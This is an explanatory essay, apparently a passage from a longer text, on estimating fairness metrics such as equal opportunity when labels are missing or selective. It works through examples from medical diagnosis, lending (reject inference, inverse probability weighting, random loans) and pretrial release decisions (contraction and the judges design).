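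The error reductions were large, though none of the datasets was medical. With 200 labels and a small neural network, the average error in the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 16.3 to 4.3 percentage points on an income dataset. On a reoffending dataset, it fell from 10.0 to 1.9. But on German credit data, the error for the gap between men and women rose from 0.7 to 1.6.

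A curve with only three parameters can be fitted with few labels, but if the real relationship has a different shape, the estimate stays wrong however many labels the auditor collects. Ji and colleagues noticed that their intervals became overconfident as the labelled sample grew, and suspected that this kind of mismatch was the cause.

Gao and Gronsbell confirmed the problem in simulations with a non-Bayesian version of the method. When the curve was correct, it was the most precise method they tested. When the relationship between score and illness also depended on another patient characteristic, the method substantially underestimated the gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels instead of 400, coverage fell below 40% because the intervals had narrowed around a wrong estimate. Infairness is therefore the safer choice for an audit.

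### When these estimates go wrong

Calibrating both groups together can hide a difference in their true positive rates. Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of scores, and in both groups half of the patients in the high band and 10% of those in the middle band are ill. In the low band, 0.75% of A's patients and 2% of B's are ill, perhaps because B's patients see doctors less often and their records contain fewer warning signs. The true positive rates are then 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. An auditor who fits one calibration curve to both groups will give the same probability to patients with the same score, and will estimate a true positive rate of about 0.55 for each group.

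A non-random labelled sample is harder to fix, because collecting more labels in the same way does not remove the bias. Suppose the model catches 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, and half the cases in each group are severe, so the true positive rate is 0.60 in both groups. If group B's patients tend to reach a specialist only when they are very ill, 80% of B's labelled cases might be severe. B's true positive rate in the labelled data would then be 0.72, and the model would seem to favour B.

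In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for this situation. They assume that the labelled and unlabelled data contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, like the mild and severe cases here. An algorithm estimates those proportions from the patients' recorded features and reweights the labelled cases to match the population. The unlabelled data must be representative, but the labelled records don't need to include each person's group.

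In their experiments on synthetic data, the average error of the uncorrected estimates reached 0.25 to 0.4 when selection was most skewed. The method of Ji and colleagues also got worse as selection became more skewed, especially when half the data had labels. The corrected estimates barely changed. But the test favoured the correction, because the synthetic data fitted its assumptions and the algorithm was told how many kinds of case there were. A hospital would have to estimate that number and could not be sure that the assumptions held.

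De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed the correction partly for models that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. Labelled variants come from patients and over-represent well-studied genes and the populations that laboratories sequence most. The database often leaves out the patient's ancestry for privacy reasons, so the usual comparison between groups is impossible.

### Estimating fairness after deployment

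Once a hospital starts using a model, it applies the model to new patients before their diagnoses are confirmed. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, notes that metrics such as equal opportunity often can't be calculated at this stage. The hospital still has labels for earlier patients, but its current patients may differ from them.

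*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called SUDO on models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. SUDO takes new images that the model gave similar scores and temporarily labels them all benign. It trains a classifier to tell them apart from known malignant images, then tests that classifier on other images with confirmed labels. It then repeats the process, labelling the new images malignant and using known benign images for comparison. If one classifier does much better than the other, the new images probably belong mostly to one class. If the two do about equally well, the new images are probably a mixture, and the original model has not separated benign from malignant.

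On a set of 656 images, SUDO gave values of 0.60 for patients with light skin and 0.58 for those with dark skin. The confirmed labels also showed better results for light skin, where 83% of the lesions the model called benign were benign, compared with 78% for dark skin. SUDO therefore got the direction right, but a difference of 0.02 in one small dataset could easily be chance, and it does not translate into a gap in true or false positive rates. The scoping review *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* recommends SUDO for identifying bias in high-stakes tools without labels, but this experiment is not enough to support that recommendation.

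Another approach is to alter old labelled images to resemble those of new patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for chest X-rays, simulating changes in scanner and patient demographics. The predicted changes in performance correlated with the real ones at 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. Changes caused by demographics were harder to predict than those caused by scanners, and the experiment did not measure gaps in performance between groups.

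An auditor can also make an assumption about what has changed. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that a disease becomes more or less common in each group, but that ill patients still look like earlier ill patients in the same group, and healthy patients like earlier healthy ones. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds before deployment still does. Selection rates and precision can change. The auditor can even work out the new base rate without labels:

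base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the three-band example, suppose the model previously flagged 6% of patients, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.032. If it now flags 8%, the formula gives a base rate of about 8.5%, up from 5%, and precision rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

Asiaee and Aryan's experiments agreed with the theory. On synthetic data, the equalised odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. But they constructed the shifts to satisfy their assumption, so the experiments do not show whether real patient populations change this way. Screening programmes, for instance, tend to find milder cases. If the model catches 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, and the mild share grows from half to three quarters, its true positive rate falls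 from 0.60 to 0.50.

One could instead assume that patients with a given score are as likely to be ill as before, but that more patients have high scores. Precision then stays at 0.50, and the true positive rate rises to 0.67 if the unflagged patients are split between the middle and low bands in the same proportions as before. The two assumptions therefore give different answers from the same increase in flagged patients. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) offers a compromise that lets the base rate and a few patient characteristics change together, but it also relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

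*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead calculates the largest fairness gap that could arise if the population differed from the sample by a limited amount. In 10,000 repeated samples from a credit dataset, this worst-case figure was usually above the true gap, as intended. The auditor still has to decide how large a difference to allow for.

A hospital can collect some new labels instead of choosing between these assumptions. A clinician could read 200 randomly chosen charts from the newly flagged patients in about 33 hours. That would estimate precision to within about 0.07, enough to distinguish 0.50 from 0.64. To estimate the new true positive rate, the clinician would also have to read charts from patients the model did not flag.

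## Loan applicants who were refused

A lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so its labels are selective. It can't get a label for a refused applicant the way a hospital can get another confirmed diagnosis, by having a clinician read another chart.

Accepted applicants can be very different from the rest. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, because Monedo normally accepted about 69% of applicants. Even if everyone it refused had fallen that far behind, the rate across all applicants would have been only 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other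 way, perhaps in when people applied.

### Why accepted applicants show no gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In each group the lender accepts 500, of whom 450 repay, and refuses 500, of whom 250 would have repaid. The true positive rate is 450 / 700, or 0.64, in both groups. If 350 rather than 250 of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, B's rate would be 450 / 800, or 0.56, but the lender's records would be the same.

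An audit of accepted applicants alone would find no gap in either case. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the equal opportunity gap in such a sample is always zero, because everyone in it got a loan. The false positive rate is also 1 in every group, so the lender appears to satisfy equalised odds too.

This matters for training as well as auditing. Some software builds a lending rule by rewarding profit and penalising the gap in true positive rates. If it measures the gap only on accepted applicants, the penalty is always zero and the software maximises profit alone.

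### Reject inference

The obvious remedy is to predict the missing labels, a practice lenders call reject inference. They developed it mainly to build better credit scores, but an auditor can use the predicted labels to calculate a true positive rate.

Kozodoi and colleagues describe several ways to label refused applicants. The simplest is to label them all defaulters. Hard cut-off augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants, then labels refused applicants defaulters if the model's predicted risk for them is above a set limit. Parceling sorts refused applicants into score bands and gives each band a default rate. The lender can take the rate among accepted applicants in the same band and raise it by as much as it thinks right.

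For group A, where 10% of accepted borrowers default, these choices give very different answers:

| Assumption about the 500 refused | Imputed repayers | Measured true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All would default | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% would default, seven times the accepted rate | 150 | 0.75 |
| 50% would default, five times the accepted rate (correct here) | 250 | 0.64 |
| 10% would default, the same as the accepted rate | 450 | 0.50 |

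Labelling every refused applicant a defaulter gives a rate of 1, which is no better than leaving them out. A hard cut-off gives the same result if the lender reuses the model and limit from its original decisions, because everyone it refused is above that limit. The middle rows depend on a multiplier that the lender cannot estimate from the accepted applicants' records.

Reject inference was developed to improve credit scorecards, but Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on Monedo's random sample and concluded that it has only "modest potential to improve scorecard performance". Their own method leaves out the refused applicants who look least like accepted borrowers, whose repayment is hard to predict, and labels the rest only when the model is confident. That is sensible when training a credit score, but a true positive rate depends on the number of repayers among all refused applicants,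 including those who are hard to predict.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with evaluation. Their procedure gives each refused applicant a probability of default, usually from an old credit score, and draws a random label from it. It then calculates the accuracy measure on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. Using this procedure to choose how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%. An auditor could calculate a true positive rate in the same way, although the study did not examine gaps between groups. Averaging removes the noise from individual draws, but if the old score overstates the risk of default, every draw will contain too few repayers.

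### How imputation errors distort the gap

Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for the distortion. Imputation does not affect the number of accepted applicants who repaid, because those labels are real. It changes only the total number of repayers, by which the auditor divides. For one group, let

- b be the true base rate
- r be the refusal rate
- e be the average imputation error among refused applicants, meaning the imputed label minus the true one
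- q be the base rate after imputation, which is b + r × e.

The true rate is the share of the group that was accepted and repaid, divided by b. The measured rate is the same share divided by q. The measured rate is therefore the true rate times b / q, and since b = q − r × e,

measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r × e / q)

Suppose the auditor correctly imputes 250 repayers in group A but imputes only 150 in group B, where the true number is also 250. For B, r is 0.5, e is (150 − 250) / 500 = −0.2, and q is (450 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.6. The multiplier is 1 + 0.1 / 0.6, or 1.17, which raises B's measured rate from 0.64 to 0.75. The auditor therefore reports a gap of 0.11 in B's favour when there is none.

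Underestimating how many refused applicants would have repaid makes a lender look better, because it reduces the number of good customers the lender seems to have missed. A model that underrates group B will therefore make the lender appear generous to group B, and can hide a real gap between the groups. If 350 of B's refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved 0.56 of B's good customers. An auditor who assumes that refused applicants in both groups would repay equally often will impute 250 and report 0.64, the same as for A.

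Even if the average error e is the same in both groups, the distortion is larger in a group with more refusals and fewer repayers, because it also depends on r / q.

The formula leads to two conditions that together guarantee that the true gap is no larger than a chosen limit, ω. Let v be the larger of the two groups' values of r × e / q. The conditions are:

- the measured gap is at most (1 − v) × ω / 2
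- the two groups' values of r × e / q differ by at most (1 − v) × ω / 2.

These conditions are demanding. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the imputation is correct for group A but too pessimistic for group B. Then v is 0, and each condition allows 0.025. To meet them, the auditor could miss at most 17 of the 250 refused applicants in group B who would have repaid. The auditor in the example above missed 100. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an audit that fails them might still reach the right answer.

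An auditor can't check the second condition directly, because e is the error among people whose labels are missing. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from accepted applicants by giving more weight to those who resemble the refused ones.

### Inverse probability weighting

If a lender accepts one in six applicants of a certain kind, each one it accepts can represent six applicants of that kind. This is inverse probability weighting, where each person with a known label is weighted by 1 divided by their probability of acceptance.

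Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A have long credit records. The lender accepts them all and they all repay. The other 600 have short records, and the lender accepts 100 of these at random, of whom 50 repay. Each of the 100 gets a weight of 6, so the estimated number of repayers with short records is 50 × 6 = 300. The estimated total number of repayers is 700, and the estimated true positive rate is 450 / 700, or 0.64, which is correct.

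The auditor can use the same 100 borrowers to check the imputation model. If it predicted that 30 would repay and 50 did, its average error was −0.2. The 500 refused applicants all have short records too, so the best estimate of e is also −0.2, and the auditor can correct for it.

Weighting fails for people whom the lender never accepts. Suppose 300 of the 600 applicants with short records have also defaulted before, and the lender refuses them all. It accepts 100 of the other 300, and 50 repay. Each of these 100 borrowers now gets a weight of 3, so the 50 who repay represent 150 repayers. The estimated total is 550 repayers, and the estimated true positive rate is 450 / 550, or 0.82. This estimate leaves out the 300 applicants with a past default, because no accepted borrower can represent them. The true rate is 0.82 if none of them would repay and 0.53 if all of them would. Weighting therefore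 requires that every applicant had some chance of acceptance, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity.

A very small chance of acceptance satisfies the condition but gives noisy estimates. If the lender accepts 1% of some type of applicant, each accepted applicant gets a weight of 100, and a single default can noticeably change the result. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this noise by pooling all the rules the lender has used over time. Someone with a 1% chance under each of 50 rules has about a 39% chance of acceptance under at least one, so the weight falls from 100 to about 2.5.

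The weights also have to reflect everything that affected both the decision and repayment, including anything a loan officer noticed but did not record.

Valdrighi and colleagues add a margin to the estimate of e to allow for sampling error. The margin grows as accepted and refused applicants become less alike, and shrinks as the lender collects more labels. Their proof has a gap because it only limits how far the imputed labels can be too optimistic, while the conditions concern errors in either direction. A lender would also need a limit on pessimism, which was the problem in the example.

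### A simulated lender

Valdrighi and colleagues tested their approach, called SELLF, on a simulated lender. They took the distribution of credit scores and the chance of repayment at each score from real US data on Black and white borrowers, with scores grouped into ten bands. Almost half of the Black applicants started in the two lowest bands, while white applicants were spread almost evenly across all ten. They invented the rest of the simulation. A borrower's score rose one band after repayment and fell one band after default, and a refused applicant's score stayed the same. The lender earned 0.2 units from a repaid loan and lost 0.8 on a default, so it broke even when 80% of borrowers repaid.

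SELLF imputes the missing labels and penalises the measured gap in true positive rates. The target was a gap of at most 0.05. SELLF also penalises lending rules that make accepted and refused applicants too different, which encourages the lender to accept some applicants of every kind.

| Method | Labels used | True gap | Final funds (starting from 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Accepted applicants | 0.38 | 1,625 |
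| Three existing fairness methods | Accepted applicants | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| SELLF | Accepted, plus imputed | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, refusing the least likely applicants outright | Accepted, plus imputed | 0.05 | 1,326 |
| Existing fairness method with all true labels | Everyone | 0.05 | 1,157 |

The three existing fairness methods made about as much profit as the profit-only method and left similar gaps, as expected if their fairness penalty was always zero. SELLF met the target but made about 60% less profit. It accepted more applicants than the method that had all the true labels, which reduced its reliance on imputed labels.

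The version in the fourth row refused anyone it had given less than a 25% chance of acceptance. This violates the overlap condition, yet the gap was only 0.05. That is encouraging, but the simulation was an easy case because repayment depended only on race and a score with ten possible values, both of which the lender recorded. A real lender has to predict repayment from hundreds of characteristics and may still lack the ones that affect it most.

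SELLF did less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise the share of each group that would pass an exam. The gap was 0.12 with SELLF and 0.15 with the method that ignored fairness, and no method came close to 0.05.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

A lender may have a choice of many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. Suppose one model wrongly refuses 250 repayers in group A and 250 in group B, while another refuses 150 in A and 350 in B. Both wrongly accept 50 defaulters per group. The two models make the same total number of errors, but the first has a true positive rate of 0.64 in both groups, while the second has a rate of 0.79 in A and 0.50 in B.

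*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* presents a method, FaiRS, for searching among such models. The user sets a limit on the average prediction error, such as 1% more than the current model's. FaiRS then finds the models within that limit that have the smallest and largest gaps. This is useful in US lending cases because regulators ask whether a lender could have offered more loans to minority applicants without increasing defaults. As with hiring tools, an equally accurate model with a much smaller gap would make the current one harder to defend.

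With selective labels, both the prediction error and any gap that depends on repayment have to be estimated. FaiRS fits a model of default to the funded loans and uses it to predict outcomes for the other applicants. One version keeps the real outcomes for funded loans, and another replaces them with predictions too. Both assume that every applicant had some chance of being funded (overlap) and that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, funding was unrelated to whether they would default.

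The lending test used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The median loan was A$10,000. About 44.9% of the applications were funded, meaning that the bank approved the loan and the applicant took it up, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Some of the missing labels therefore belong to people who turned down the bank's offer. People from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the funded loans, which implies funding rates of about 41% for them and 46% for everyone else.

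Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so the researchers generated artificial funding decisions and defaults for all the applicants, using models fitted to a larger sample of the bank's data. They measured the gap as the difference in average predicted default risk between disadvantaged and other regions, which is a form of demographic parity, not equal opportunity. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random defaulter than for a random repayer.

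Across the models in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, the gap ranged from roughly 0 to 0.04 and AUC from about 0.66 to 0.70. When FaiRS used predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants, it reduced the gap with little change in AUC. Evaluating the models only on funded applicants understated every model's gap and made some models look more accurate than they were. A lender that tests new models only on its existing borrowers could therefore choose the wrong one.

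We can learn little about the bank from the size of these gaps. When fitting the default model, the researchers sampled defaulters much more heavily than repayers, so default rates in the artificial data are not comparable with the real 2.0%. They also generated funding and default from recorded characteristics alone, so the method's main assumption is guaranteed to hold there.

The paper gives a full range of gaps only for predictions of reoffending. Among models with an average error within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120, compared with 0.194 for COMPAS. Among defendants who did reoffend, which is closer to an equal opportunity comparison, the difference ranged from 0.049 to 0.125, compared with 0.156 for COMPAS. Choosing another model of similar accuracy could therefore reduce this second gap but not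 eliminate it. The data left out defendants who stayed in jail, and the analysis did not correct for this.

### Lending at random

A lender can avoid much of this guesswork by granting some loans it would normally refuse. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) show in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that waiting for more data is not enough if a lender always refuses people below a fixed score, because it never learns whether any of them would repay. Retraining the model on new borrowers may not help. If the model already predicts their repayment correctly, a typical learning algorithm has no errors to correct, so the lender keeps refusing the same people.

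They illustrated this with simulated applicants based on US credit scores from 300 to 820. A new lender that needed 70% of borrowers to repay started with a fixed minimum score, collected data and trained a model on the results. When the minimum was 650 or higher, the resulting lending rule achieved demographic parity but was essentially useless, however much data the lender collected.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every applicant a known, positive chance of a loan, which inverse probability weighting requires. The lender can still accept everyone it expects to repay, and accept each of the others with a probability that falls as their predicted risk rises. Accepting applicants purely at random would give cleaner data but would cost the lender much more.

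They tested this approach on the COMPAS data, with release from custody in place of a loan. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds, rules with some randomness had the higher average payoff, even counting their losses while learning. These rules also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The researchers did not measure equal opportunity, and they assumed that the COMPAS records represented everyone, although the records already excluded people whom courts had kept in jail.

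An audit needs fewer random loans than training does. In the example with 500 refused applicants per group, suppose the lender gives loans to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants in one group, and 50 repay. The estimated repayment rate among that group's refused applicants is 50%, plus or minus about nine percentage points, which puts the group's true positive rate between 0.60 and 0.69. Without the random loans, it could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1. Doing this in both groups would give a margin of error of about 0.06 on the gap between their true positive rates, small enough to rule out the false gap of 0.11 that the bad imputation produced.

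The lender has to accept more defaults to get this information. Half of those 100 loans go bad, compared with a tenth of its normal ones. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans went bad, compared with about 770 expected at the normal default rate. A lender could limit its losses by making the random loans small, but someone who would repay €200 might not repay €5,000, so the labels might not apply to larger loans.

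Random lending can also harm borrowers. A person who gets a random loan and defaults may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a default lowered the borrower's score, while a refusal left it unchanged. If one group's refused applicants would default more often, random lending will harm a larger share of that group's borrowers, even though its purpose is to check whether the lender treats them fairly.

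## Defendants held before trial

A lender can learn about refused applicants by granting a few loans at random. Courts don't release defendants at random, but some assign cases to judges by rota. Because some judges release far more people than others, a defendant's release can depend partly on which judge was on duty. An auditor can use this chance variation to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

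The label is whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released before trial. Misconduct usually means a missed court date or a new arrest, though arrest is an imperfect measure of offending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that this outcome is missing for detained defendants, because they cannot miss a court date and have very little opportunity to commit a new crime. Judges often set bail, and defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail, so detention is not always the judge's choice.

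### Facts that only the judge sees

At a bail hearing, a judge can learn things that aren't recorded in the data. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half have an employer who vouches for them in court. If released, 10% of this group would commit misconduct, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases 450 defendants from the first group and 100 from the second, so 45 + 50 = 95 released defendants commit misconduct.

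If the judge had released everyone, the number would have been 300. Inverse probability weighting can correct a lender's figures, but here it gives about 173. The auditor sees only that the judge released 55% of people with this record, so they give every released defendant the same weight, 1 / 0.55. The correct weights are 1.1 for people with an employer in court and 5 for the others, but the data don't show who belongs to which group. An imputation model trained on the released defendants would make the same mistake, predicting a 17% risk for everyone with this record.

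### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a way to compare a model with human judges without filling in any missing labels. Their method, contraction, needs judges who see comparable defendants but differ in leniency. It has four steps:

1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
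3. Move the riskiest from "released" to "detained" until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.
4. Compare the misconduct among those who remain with the misconduct among the people the stricter judge released.

Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 270 commit misconduct, and the stricter judge releases 700, of whom 180 do. From the lenient judge's 900, the model selects the 200 it rates riskiest. If 110 of those 200 committed misconduct, detaining all 200 would leave 700 released defendants, of whom 160 committed misconduct, compared with 180 of the stricter judge's 700.

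Unrecorded facts do not bias this comparison, because it uses only observed outcomes and defendants were assigned to judges at random. But the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained throughout, including any who looked harmless on paper and whom the model alone would have released. Contraction therefore evaluates the model as a second filter after a lenient judge, and it can't evaluate release rates above 90%, because no judge in the data released a larger share of defendants.

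It is also not a full fairness audit. To find the model's release rate among people who would commit misconduct, the auditor has to divide the 160 by the total number of such people. That total is between 270 and 370, depending on how many of the 100 people who were never released would have committed misconduct.

### Three numbers per group

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, showed that an auditor can get both error rates without knowing any detained defendant's label. They code misconduct as 1 and treat a recommendation to release as a yes. For each racial group, let

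- s be the share of defendants the tool recommends releasing
- μ be the mean misconduct risk, which is the base rate, the share who would commit misconduct if released
- ρ be the joint moment, the share whom the tool recommends releasing and who would commit misconduct.

The two release rates are then

release rate among defendants who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among defendants who would not = (s − ρ) / (1 − μ)

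The auditor knows s because the tool can make a recommendation for every defendant, detained or not. That leaves two unknown averages per group.

The coding is easy to misread. With misconduct coded 1, the people a court should release are those coded 0, so equal opportunity for release compares their release rates across groups. In a lending audit, where 1 means "would repay", equal opportunity concerns people coded 1. Arnold and colleagues mistakenly link equal opportunity to "false-negative rates", which in their notation describe people who would commit misconduct, but then correctly define it as equal release rates for people who would not.

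### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released everybody, both unknowns could be measured directly from that judge's cases. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues estimate them by extrapolating from the trend across real judges.

Suppose that in one group, 24% of the people released by judges with a 60% release rate commit misconduct, and 30% of those released by judges with an 80% release rate do. The misconduct rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. A straight line through these two points, extended to a release rate of 100%, gives 36% as the estimate of μ.

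The auditor does the same for the joint moment, which is the share of each judge's released defendants who both committed misconduct and would have been released by the tool. If this share is 20% for the stricter judges and 21% for the more lenient ones, the line reaches 22%. If the tool recommends release for 75% of all defendants, it would release 0.22 / 0.36 = 61% of those who would commit misconduct and (0.75 − 0.22) / 0.64 = 83% of those who would not.

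Arnold and colleagues assume that judges see comparable defendants and that the fitted line or curve holds all the way to a 100% release rate. Their method doesn't require the assumption, common in similar studies, that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would.

An audit of judges' own decisions needs less extrapolation. Multiplying a judge's release rate by the misconduct rate among the people released gives the joint moment directly, so only μ has to be extrapolated.

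### The New York estimates

The data covered 595,186 cases in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, involving 367,434 white or Black defendants and 268 judges. Arnold and colleagues left out more than half of all arraignments, mainly because the case ended at the hearing or was likely to be dismissed. Judges released 76.7% of the white defendants and 69.5% of the Black defendants. Among those released, 26.6% of the white defendants and 33.2% of the Black defendants committed misconduct.

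The city assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar in each of its five county courthouses, so the researchers compared judges within the same court and period. Lenient and strict judges had similar defendants, and a joint test did not reject random assignment (p = 0.11).

The tool was a machine-learning model with 38 inputs covering the charges, criminal history and characteristics such as age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. Arnold and colleagues trained it on released defendants and set its cut-off so that it would release 73% of all defendants, the same share as the judges did. It was a research model that the city was not using.

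The most flexible curve, a local linear fit that gives more weight to nearby judges, put mean misconduct risk at 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants. The joint moments were 0.226 and 0.213, respectively. The model's release rates averaged 73% and differed by 10.4 percentage points, which implies rates of about 78.4% for white defendants and 68.0% for Black defendants. These figures determine the full two-by-two table for each group.

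| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct, release recommended | 226 | 213 |
| Would commit misconduct, detention recommended | 120 | 223 |
| Would not, release recommended | 558 | 467 |
| Would not, detention recommended | 96 | 97 |
| Release rate among those who would | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Release rate among those who would not | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The model would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the release rates differ by only about 2.5 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues found that this smaller difference was statistically significant only at low release rates. At the 73% release rate, the model therefore roughly satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

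The overall gap is the average of the two gaps, each weighted by how common its label is among all defendants. It was 7.9 points, about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. A simpler model, based on a risk score that many US courts use, had an overall gap of 6.7 points. For both models, the gap grew as the cut-off became stricter.

By the same formulas, the city's judges released about 59% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 53% of the Black defendants who would. These estimates take the mean risks as given and ignore differences between courthouses. The judges' overall gap is about 5 points, so at the same release rate the model treats the two groups less equally than the judges did.

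Measured by predictive parity, the disparity is reversed. Of the people recommended for detention, 56% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants would have committed misconduct, so by this metric the model recommends detaining white defendants on weaker grounds. The metrics conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute, and in both cases the groups' base rates differ. However, the estimates for people recommended for detention are noisy.

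### How much depends on the curve

Arnold and colleagues also fitted a straight line and a quadratic curve. The first three rows of this table show their estimates, and the two gaps below them follow from the formulas.

| White / Black, or white minus Black | Straight line | Quadratic | Local linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean misconduct risk | 0.338 / 0.400 | 0.319 / 0.394 | 0.346 / 0.436 |
| Joint moment | 0.207 / 0.202 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.226 / 0.213 |
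| Overall gap | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Release-rate gap, would commit misconduct | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Release-rate gap, would not | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

The overall gap hardly changes, but its two components do. The model falls short of equal opportunity by about 7 points with a straight line, but slightly favours Black defendants with a quadratic. The overall gap is therefore a much more secure finding than the model's rough satisfaction of equal opportunity.

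The overall gap is stable because the known release rates nearly determine it. Within each group, the release rates for defendants who would and would not commit misconduct must average to the group's recommended rate, so an estimate that makes one too high must make the other too low. If the white joint moment is wrong by 0.01, the release rate among white defendants who would commit misconduct changes by 2.9 points, but the overall gap changes by only 0.2 points. The overall gap is in effect the demographic parity gap with a modest correction for the difference in risk.

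This probably also helps explain why the missing labels had so little effect on the estimate of the overall gap. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the gap was 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They concluded that selection bias was small in this setting. However, they made that comparison only for the overall gap. The separate error rates depend much more on the missing labels and could be further off.

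An audit of only the released defendants is at least informative here, unlike the lender's audit of accepted applicants. The judges, not the model under audit, decided whom to release and therefore whose labels were known. As a result, the released defendants include many whom the model would have detained.

### Removing the gap from a risk score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same variation between judges to audit and change a risk score. They began with a linear model that predicts misconduct from 12 common inputs, such as prior convictions and the type of charge. Race is not an input, but some inputs differ by race even among people with the same label. For example, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants with the same misconduct label to have a prior felony conviction, which raises the score.

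To correct for this, the researchers adjust each input before fitting the model. If Black defendants had on average 0.3 more prior convictions than white defendants with the same label, they would subtract 0.3 from every Black defendant's count. Calculating that difference requires labels for everyone, so they extrapolate the averages across judges, as before.

In the September 2024 draft by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, the ordinary model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same label. The adjustment removed this gap, and the mean squared error of the predictions fell by 12.1%. The draft calls this result a rare "free lunch", but the accuracy gain came from correcting the model for missing labels, which cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The error figures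 also rely on the extrapolation, because nobody can check a prediction for a detained defendant.

The gap that Arnold and colleagues removed is also an average over both labels, so a score could still be too high for Black defendants who would not commit misconduct and too low for those who would. Because the adjustment explicitly uses each defendant's race, a court that adopted it might face a claim of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their race. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal position as unclear.

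### Where the extrapolation can go wrong

Some New York judges released at least 85% of defendants, but none released everyone. The curve therefore has no data in its last stretch, which covers the people whom even lenient judges detain. The local linear estimate implies that about 67% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released, while the quadratic estimate implies about 54%. If the people whom every judge detains are much more dangerous than the next most risky group, misconduct could rise steeply as the release rate nears 100%, and no curve fitted to the existing judges would show it.

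Judges may also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example from civil liability. One judge holds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another holds 55% and 45% liable. Their overall liability rates are 59% and 51%, so they appear to differ slightly in strictness, although the second judge is close to guessing.

In bail, this would matter if judges' skill were correlated with their leniency. Suppose 40% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Strict judges release 60% of defendants and choose well, so only 15% of those released commit misconduct. Lenient judges release 80% and choose badly, so 35% of those released do. A straight line through these two points, extended to a release rate of 100%, gives a mean risk of 55%, which is 15 points too high. If skill is unrelated to leniency, differences in skill scatter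 the points around the line but do not tilt it in this way.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. But about 14% of released defendants in New York had posted bail, which gives them a financial reason to return to court. If stricter judges rely more on cash bail, the defendants they release may behave better for that reason, and the line will again be too steep. Arnold and colleagues regard the assumption as standard and cite earlier studies that support it.

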